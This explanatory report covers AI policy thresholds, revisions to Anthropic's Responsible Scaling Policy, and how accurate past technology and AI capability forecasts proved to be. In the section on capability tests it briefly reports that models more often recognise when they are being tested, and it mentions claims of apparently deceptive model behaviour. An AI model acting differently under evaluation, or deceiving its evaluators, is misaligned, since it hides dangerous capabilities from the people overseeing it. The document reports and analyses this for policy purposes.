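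A permanent law offers less certainty than it seems, because legislators may rewrite it hastily after a scandal. A company can plan around a review date or a trigger that the government publishes in advance. Reuel and Undheim would also keep binding minimum standards in force while the details change. These replies are convincing for scheduled reviews, but less so for a regulator who can change a threshold at will, unless the law limits how far and how often she can move it.

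Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule. If, for example, they have a 20% chance of succeeding at each review and nobody restores the rule, the chance that they have weakened it after five reviews is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Campaigners for stricter rules get the same five opportunities, but a large AI company can afford to send experts to every review, while a charity may manage only one. Reuel and Undheim list capture by industry among the risks of their proposal, and observe that most of the up-to-date expertise is inside the companies.

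A company has a harder time distorting the facts when one body gathers the evidence and another writes the rules, as in aviation. Funding independent research, as Congress did on fine particles, also makes this harder, but neither measure gives the charity more staff.

### Reviews that change nothing

Officials required to review a rule can hold a consultation, publish a report and still leave the rule as it was. They can also miss the deadline, as the Environmental Protection Agency often has with its five-year reviews. Some of those reviews went ahead only after campaigners sued.

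A serious review may rightly leave a rule unchanged. To distinguish it from an empty one, legislators can require officials to state beforehand what evidence would make them change the rule, and afterwards whether they found it. Legislators can also let citizens enforce the review deadline in court or attach a consequence to missing it, such as automatic expiry or automatic tightening of the rule. Each default favours one side, so choosing between them partly means deciding who should bear the harm from delay.

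### Thresholds that measure the wrong thing

A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous models even when it is up to date. Computing power is easy to measure, but Reuel and Undheim warn that better algorithms could produce the same capability with less of it, and that companies might train models to just below the limit. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Xavier concludes that a rule based only on the scale of training is likely to be incomplete.

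Capability tests measure something closer to the dangers people fear, but they can fail too. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. If a test doesn't set off a trigger, officials can't tell from that result alone whether the capability is absent or the test missed it. They could use several measures and check them against reports of real incidents, but somebody would still have to notice if all the measures stopped tracking the danger.

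People may also explain a warning away when it comes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. According to the post, AI models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. Nobody had made that promise, so the example doesn't show that companies break written commitments, and it may show that the 2020 threshold would have been too cautious. But a company that reaches its own threshold can always say that the threshold was too cautious, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has learned something or is just unwilling to keep its commitment.

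### Commitments that developers can revise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the oldest if-then commitments. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company has revised the policy often, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions up to April 2026.

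The third major version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, was a substantial rewrite. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. The company argued that, with competitors pressing ahead, following that principle blindly would not make the world safer. Anthropic (2026) describes the changes as reinforcing what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent.

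Karnofsky supported the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that one of his original goals was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A commitment could do that without being unbreakable, as long as the company would be embarrassed to fall short. This is a reasonable defence of the policy as a way to motivate that work, but a government that had relied on the promise to pause would have lost that protection through the same revision process that advocates recommend.

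Rules that can be revised can be loosened as easily as tightened, and competition pushes companies that set their own rules to loosen them. A law could reduce that pressure by holding every developer in a country to the same trigger. GovAI notes that legislators in California, New York and the EU have already drawn on companies' frameworks. Developers in other countries could still continue without the safeguards, and Anthropic gave this kind of competition as its reason for changing course.

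## How accurate past technology forecasts turned out to be

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser observed that optimists about long-range forecasting cite old forecasts that look prescient, while pessimists cite ones that failed badly. A fairer test is to check every forecast in a set. Researchers who have done this for forecasts looking more than ten years ahead report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from what they counted as a success.

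### Inventions and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped little if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

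Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted technological change itself. The royal commission that worried about dust from cars similarly knew about the invention but misjudged its effects. If this holds for AI, a good record of forecasting what AI systems can do is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting the harm they will cause.

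### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), a founding text of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 45 of the 100 forecasts were accurate. Eight experts from industry and universities rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

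The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. He thinks this was because computers and communications equipment were already getting visibly and steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Falling costs then let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

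This supports extending trends, but Albright, like Farmer and Lafond, already knew which trends had lasted.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that 90% to 95% of the innovations would arrive, or only that this share had a good chance of arriving. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue in their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put the odds on these at about even, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they should have given each of the hundred innovations in the first list a higher probability than that.

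Muehlhauser concludes that the forecasters expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, although he finds it hard to imagine anyone being so confident in such radical forecasts. They would have been overconfident even if they had meant somewhat lower probabilities. If 45% of the innovations arrived, giving each one a probability of 92% would produce a Brier score of 0.47. Giving each one 83% would produce 0.39, and 65% would produce 0.29. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every innovation a 50% chance.

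Albright's pass mark was strict, which makes the forecasts look somewhat worse. If five experts rated a forecast 2 and three rated it 3, it failed with an average of about 2.4, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. But another 38 forecasts would have to pass under a more lenient rule to bring the total to 83.

### Hundreds of forecasts at once

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked for features that make a forecast more likely to succeed. They had analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They called a forecast successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

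*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which about 38% to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more. The study excluded the few forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, so the 14% describes horizons of roughly 11 to 20 years. Fye and colleagues tested nine features, of which only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference, with quantitative methods doing best. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

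Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to longer horizons for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She took 769 forecasts from 16 reports that Open Philanthropy had chosen. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and all had horizons of at least ten years. Her team could establish what had happened for only 435 of them. She then removed 12 whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, all of them failures. About 36% of the remaining 423 succeeded.

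| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% |
| Describing a trend without measuring it | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or economic models | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, by far more than chance would explain. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and every forecast in the second row came from one NASA report. NASA also had an advantage over RAND's experts, because it was often forecasting spacecraft that it might build itself. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the subject would require the kind of experiment Muehlhauser wanted, in which several methods are applied to the same questions.

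In Mullins's sample, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at a date she could establish, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts that extended a measured trend. These figures don't support Fye and colleagues' earlier suggestion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

Her conclusion that every method beats a random guess is also too generous. She estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, but the experts succeeded only 17% of the time. She tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing and treated a "no" as evidence that it was better. With only 58 forecasts, experts could be slightly worse than guessing and still pass that test.

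### Eighty-one military forecasts

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They collected predictions made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They reduced these to 81 statements, for example that a robotic vehicle would work as a scout.

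Ten senior army scientists then rated the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A statement was entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, the system it described had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 81% of the statements were correct. Kott and Perconti also counted statements that had pointed to a line of research still active and making progress, and 89% qualified.

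Forecasts were more accurate for systems that gather or process information (0.87 on average) than for weapons, vehicles and armour (0.65). Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. The lowest-scoring category includes two contradictory forecasts, one that an electromagnetic gun would operate on a gunship in the air and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have such a gun. One had to be right and the other wrong, so together they pull the average towards 0.5 whatever happened.

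The study may understate the forecasters' accuracy. The scientists gave their ratings at least two years before 2020, and a few of the original predictions were for 2025, so a few of the statements marked false may have come true on time.

### Why one study reports 14% and another 76%

Part of the gap comes from the choice of documents. Mullins used the same rule as Fye and colleagues, but 37% of the technology forecasts Mullins assessed succeeded, compared with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found at long horizons. Open Philanthropy had looked for reports whose authors seemed careful and aware of how hard long-range forecasting is, which may have raised the success rate.

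The scoring rules probably account for much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Under Mullins's 30% rule, a forecast is wrong if the technology arrives too early, and Mullins treats "by 2020" as a forecast for 2020. Kott and Perconti count any date up to 2020 as correct. They also give partial credit, while Mullins's success rates count each forecast as either right or wrong.

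The researchers also treated cautious wording differently. Mullins excluded forecasts that something "may" or "could" happen, and read "likely" and "probably" as "will". Kott and Perconti removed the caveats, so they scored a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well as a claim that it would be available by then. Their method counts a cautious forecast as wrong if the technology fails to appear, and gives it full credit if the technology does appear, even though the forecast said only that it might.

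Suppose someone wrote in 2000: "If sensors improve enough, armies may have a driverless truck by 2020 that delivers supplies and evacuates the wounded." An army started using a driverless supply truck in 2012, but nobody ever built one that could evacuate the wounded.

| How a researcher scores the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Leaves out anything that says "may" | Not scored |
| Reads "may" as "will" and requires the truck within six years of 2020 | Wrong, because it came eight years early |
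| Reads "may" as "will" and requires both functions by 2020 | Wrong, because it can't evacuate anyone |
| Reads "may" as "will", accepts any date up to 2020 and gives partial credit | Half right |
| Counts anything at least half right as correct | Right |

The best rule depends on how someone will use the forecast. An army choosing which research to fund mainly needs to know what is achievable, so Kott and Perconti's rule suits it fairly well. A government that needs ten years to build a defence also needs to know the date, because if the weapon arrives eight years earlier than forecast, the defence will be unfinished.

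The 30% rule has its own faults. In 1978 forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to have jobs in 1990. The figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. She also rejected a 1975 forecast of the antennas NASA would have at its deep-space stations in 1985, because NASA already had them in 1972. Open Philanthropy points out that the forecasters were describing the world in a given year, not predicting when something would first happen.

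Policymakers can also learn little about diffusion from a high score under Kott and Perconti's rule. Their rule counts whether a system was ready, not how many armies had bought it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy.

### How much depends on the grader

Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since about 1970. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and learn about the group's answers between rounds. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how the forecasts from each of the first five surveys had turned out about twenty years later.

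| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey scored 68% if partly realised topics count as successes, slightly better than the first survey's 64%, but only 10% if they don't, about a third of the first survey's score. The surveys looked up to thirty years ahead, so a check after twenty years may have been too early for some topics. NISTEP, the Japanese institute that runs the surveys, checked 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. Its summary suggests that it included topics with later forecast dates only if they had already come true, which would have raised the first survey's score.

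Graders can disagree even more when they want to promote or attack a forecaster's reputation. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with getting 86% of 147 predictions right. The blogger Dan Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and found that 7% were right. Luu also scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and found that most of the well-known futurists he examined had poor records.

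Karnofsky is more positive in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He looked for people who had made predictions about something like AI but weren't famous merely for being right, and chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned a study of their non-fiction predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

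Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* later used language models to extract and grade predictions from one of Asimov's articles, on the same three-point scale as the original study. The model and the original study identified ten predictions in common and gave seven of them the same grade. The test was small and the models are now outdated, but it suggests that graders can disagree even when the scale is clear. A single grader's result could easily be off by more than the differences between some of the forecasting methods in Mullins's table.

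### Why a success rate says little about skill

Some of the disagreement comes from vague forecasts. In 1964 RAND's experts predicted that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The experts also predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Soldiers had had the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the prediction.

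A clear forecast that indisputably came true may still have taken no skill. Muehlhauser's example is a prediction that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. That is a sensible way to win bets, but it does not show that Caplan is a better forecaster than an engineer who gets half of a much harder list right.

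None of the studies had a good baseline, such as the answers of educated people polled at the time. Mullins's random guess is the nearest substitute, but Muehlhauser does not find it convincing, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction of a date. Many forecasts did not predict a date, such as the forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Without probabilities, researchers also can't tell whether a forecaster can separate likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knew nothing about weapons and agreed with all 81 of Kott and Perconti's statements would have scored the same 0.76. Any skill lay in choosing which statements to list. A better test is to have forecasters sort events into those they expect and those they don't. In a study Kott and Perconti describe, forecasters did this in 1981 for 18 possible developments in mental health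 care, expecting nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts were right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is some evidence of skill, but from a very small sample.

Earlier forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, since hardly any competed against others on the same questions and few exercises included a plan to check the answers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts how far their record applies to forecasters today, who may have practised on scored questions and learned to start from a base rate. These newer forecasters might do better than RAND's experts in 1964, but no one has yet scored enough of their long-range forecasts to know. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions even from the study Open Philanthropy paid for.

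### Developments that nobody forecast

Like Brier scores, all these success rates leave out important developments that were missing from the forecasts, because the researchers started with a list of predictions and checked which came true.

The share of forecasts that prove correct can differ greatly from the share of important developments that were forecast. Kott and Perconti's average score of 0.76 is equivalent to about 62 correct statements out of 81. If 100 important military technologies had appeared by 2020, including the 62 forecast correctly, the forecasters would have foreseen 62% of them. If 620 had appeared, they would have foreseen 10%, but their score would still be 0.76.

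Kott and Perconti consider this gap perhaps the most serious limitation of their work and of most other research on technology forecasts. They warn that failing to predict a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never arrives. A false alarm may waste a research budget, but after a missed prediction, they warn, a country could face "a catastrophic surprise" from an enemy that had the technology.

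Developments that forecasters missed are hard to count because there is no agreed list of what mattered. Researchers could ask a panel to name the fifty most important technologies of the past twenty years, then search older forecasts for each one. The panel would need to choose without seeing the forecasts, and someone would have to decide how closely a forecast must match a technology to count. For example, a 1964 prediction of a widely accessible data store might or might not count as foreseeing the internet. The result would be rough, but it would estimate the share of important technologies that forecasters missed, which a success rate cannot measure.

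### Whether accuracy falls with the horizon

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell from nearly 40% for forecasts within ten years to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years. The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a random guess is more likely to succeed at the longer horizon. This makes the two results easier to reconcile.

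Mullins calculated the chance that a guess would succeed at each horizon, assuming an event was equally likely in any of 59 years. The accuracy she found looks different when compared with those figures.

| Horizon | Forecasts that succeeded | Chance of success for a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 23% to 38% |

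At ten years, forecasters beat the guess by about 22 percentage points. Beyond 20 years, their advantage was between 0 and 14 points. The figures depend on the arbitrary choice of 59 years, but the window widens with the forecast horizon whatever number is used. Accuracy probably fell in Mullins's sample too, if measured in years rather than as a share of the horizon. Forecasters may also choose slower-moving subjects when they look further ahead, which would hide some of the decline. For example, a 1969 UN report projected city and rural populations as far as 2000.

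Other evidence is also consistent with accuracy falling as forecasts look further ahead. Errors in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts grew with the horizon, and Tetlock and colleagues found that political forecasts became less accurate at rates that differed by subject. The studies by Albright and by Kott and Perconti can't show whether accuracy falls with distance, because each examined forecasts for a single target year. They do show that some forecasts more than twenty years ahead come true, particularly if the forecaster needs to be right only about whether a technology will exist by then.

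Forecasts about computing and communications have been the most accurate. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, using different forecasts and different graders. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why. A textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, reports that 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials were right, compared with 18% of 22 forecasts about housing technology. These samples are small, but they suggest that computing is not the only predictable field.

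Forecasts of the economy did worst in Mullins's study, with 18% succeeding, and Wise had already found that people were worse at predicting technology's effects on society than at predicting the technology itself. Forecasts of how quickly technologies spread may be more accurate. Kott and Perconti mention a project that predicted when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries and was typically wrong by one to three years at a ten-year horizon. However, the project seems to have relied on its own experts to judge the outcomes. On this record, a forecast that AI systems will have a given ability by 2045 deserves more trust than a forecast of the year they will acquire it, and considerably more than a forecast of their effect on employment.

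## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Some of the best-known AI forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The number of radiologists doesn't measure how well software reads scans, which is what Hinton was forecasting. But his advice was bad, because there is still a shortage of radiologists.

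Larger sets of AI forecasts now exist, and most of their recent errors run the other way.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

Only one large survey of AI experts is old enough to test forecasts made ten years ahead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They replied in May and June 2016 and made up 21% of those contacted. The survey asked when each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. A random group of at least 24 respondents answered for each milestone.

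*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compares the median forecasts with what had happened by early 2023. The table lists the milestones that had been reached by then or whose forecast date had clearly passed.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
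| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
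| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | Not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | Not by 2023 |

Five milestones arrived within about a year of their forecast date, six came four or five years early, and five were overdue. AI was mostly ahead of the forecasts in language and coding and behind them in games and physical work.

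In February 2023, a Rethink Priorities post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the same forecasts. The researchers had the overall pace about right. They had expected about nine milestones to have happened, and the post judged that ten had. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

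The post calls this a fairly good job, but someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, almost as well. The researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first, because shuffling their dates at random worsened the score to 0.31. But their calibration errors cancelled out nearly all the benefit of this knowledge. Some of those errors came from the grader's method, which rounded probabilities down. If respondents gave a milestone a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, the post counted it as 10% after five and a half years.

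The graders also disagreed about which milestones AI had reached. Alexander thought AI could write the history essay by 2023. The Rethink Priorities post did not, and a teacher who marked a ChatGPT essay for the post's author gave it 5 out of 9. Alexander and the Rethink Priorities post both treated beating professional testers at every Atari game as still ahead. But *Atari early*, a post by the survey's organisers, had suggested that DeepMind's Agent57 probably met that milestone in 2020, six years before the median forecast date.

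Both gradings stop in early 2023, and another 12 of the median dates had passed by the end of 2026. Chatbots have clearly met some of these milestones, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person. Others, such as assembling any Lego set or outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres, depend on robots, and each would need a careful check to be judged fairly. Only four milestones had median dates after 2026. Two were in mathematics: matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates, by 2051, and routinely proving publishable theorems by 2066.

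### How wording moved the answers

Even the number of milestones due by 2026 depends on how the question was worded. Alexander's dates come from respondents who named the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and by those dates 28 of the 32 were due. Other respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a set number of years. When Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to both versions, 20 were due.

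Answers to the two versions of the question were inconsistent. Researchers who named a year thought AI had an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who gave a probability for ten years put it at 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because they found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate forecasts.

The wording mattered much more for forecasts of human-level AI. Most respondents forecast when machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and collectively gave this an even chance within 45 years. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and collectively gave that an even chance within 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Alexander suspects that many researchers had never thought about the question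 and made up an answer on the spot, which would explain why small changes in wording had such large effects.

Averages also hid big differences between respondents. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a researcher's answer, so there was no obvious way to identify the better-informed respondents.

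Surveys also define human-level AI differently. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues required machines to beat people at everything, at lower cost. Their survey produced later dates than previous surveys, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers' summary, attributes part of the difference to the new definition.

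The contradiction between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs persisted in later surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of every occupation becoming fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, so a politician who quotes either one without the question could misrepresent the survey.

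### The same questions six years later

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the new respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones had happened by early 2023, all earlier than the respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, the respondents expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, but it had done so in 2019.

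When a question described a milestone that AI had already reached, respondents may have assumed it meant something harder. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five new milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. Five to ten years sounds reasonable for a fairly hard problem, so people gave that answer in 2016 and again in 2022. Forecasters with firm views about dates would have changed them only in response to new evidence, while those who just repeated the same number of years would have given dates six years later than before. The median shift was three years. On this account, some of the 2016 survey's success was luck, because several fairly hard problems turned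 out to be about six years away.

Machine learning researchers' forecast for human-level AI hardly changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, the forecast was 2047, 12 years earlier than in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another to change their forecasts, and whether people's accuracy on short-range questions is linked to their long-range forecasts. The tournament had four stages and 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the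 organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Most of the 172 questions are about outcomes decades away, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
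|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a 2021 contest, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023.

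Participants were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their lead on AI is therefore weak evidence that they understood it better.

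Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

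### The expert panel

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The same experts make new forecasts every month, whereas a tournament records forecasts from a single period. Researchers can therefore see when the experts change their minds and score each round separately.

Early results show that the experts, the superforecasters and the public all underestimated progress on benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench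 Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task on METR's benchmark that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model exceeded all three medians before the survey closed.

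By then, the superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts did. They thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The tournament's ranking of the two groups therefore may not last, and a government that had used it to choose advisers would already have reason to reconsider.

Other forecasters have done better at short range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

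Forecasters can predict AI benchmark results a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, although not all do. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its predictions cover much more than benchmarks, and without a simple forecasting rule for comparison, we can't tell whether 33 hits is a good total.

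### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a survey it ran in December 2024, part of a series that began in 2016. According to Todd, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

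The researchers were looking about 30 years ahead, and on these results they were wrong by about 28 years. The panel's experts were closer. They gave a median 60% chance by 2040, but their question also counted AI that only gave substantial help. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast such progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

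One surprise can't prove that 7% was wrong, since events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. Todd's reasoning is more informative. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he expected progress on FrontierMath to be weak evidence that AI could solve open problems. People often raise this sensible doubt about benchmarks, but in mathematics the gap closed within months.

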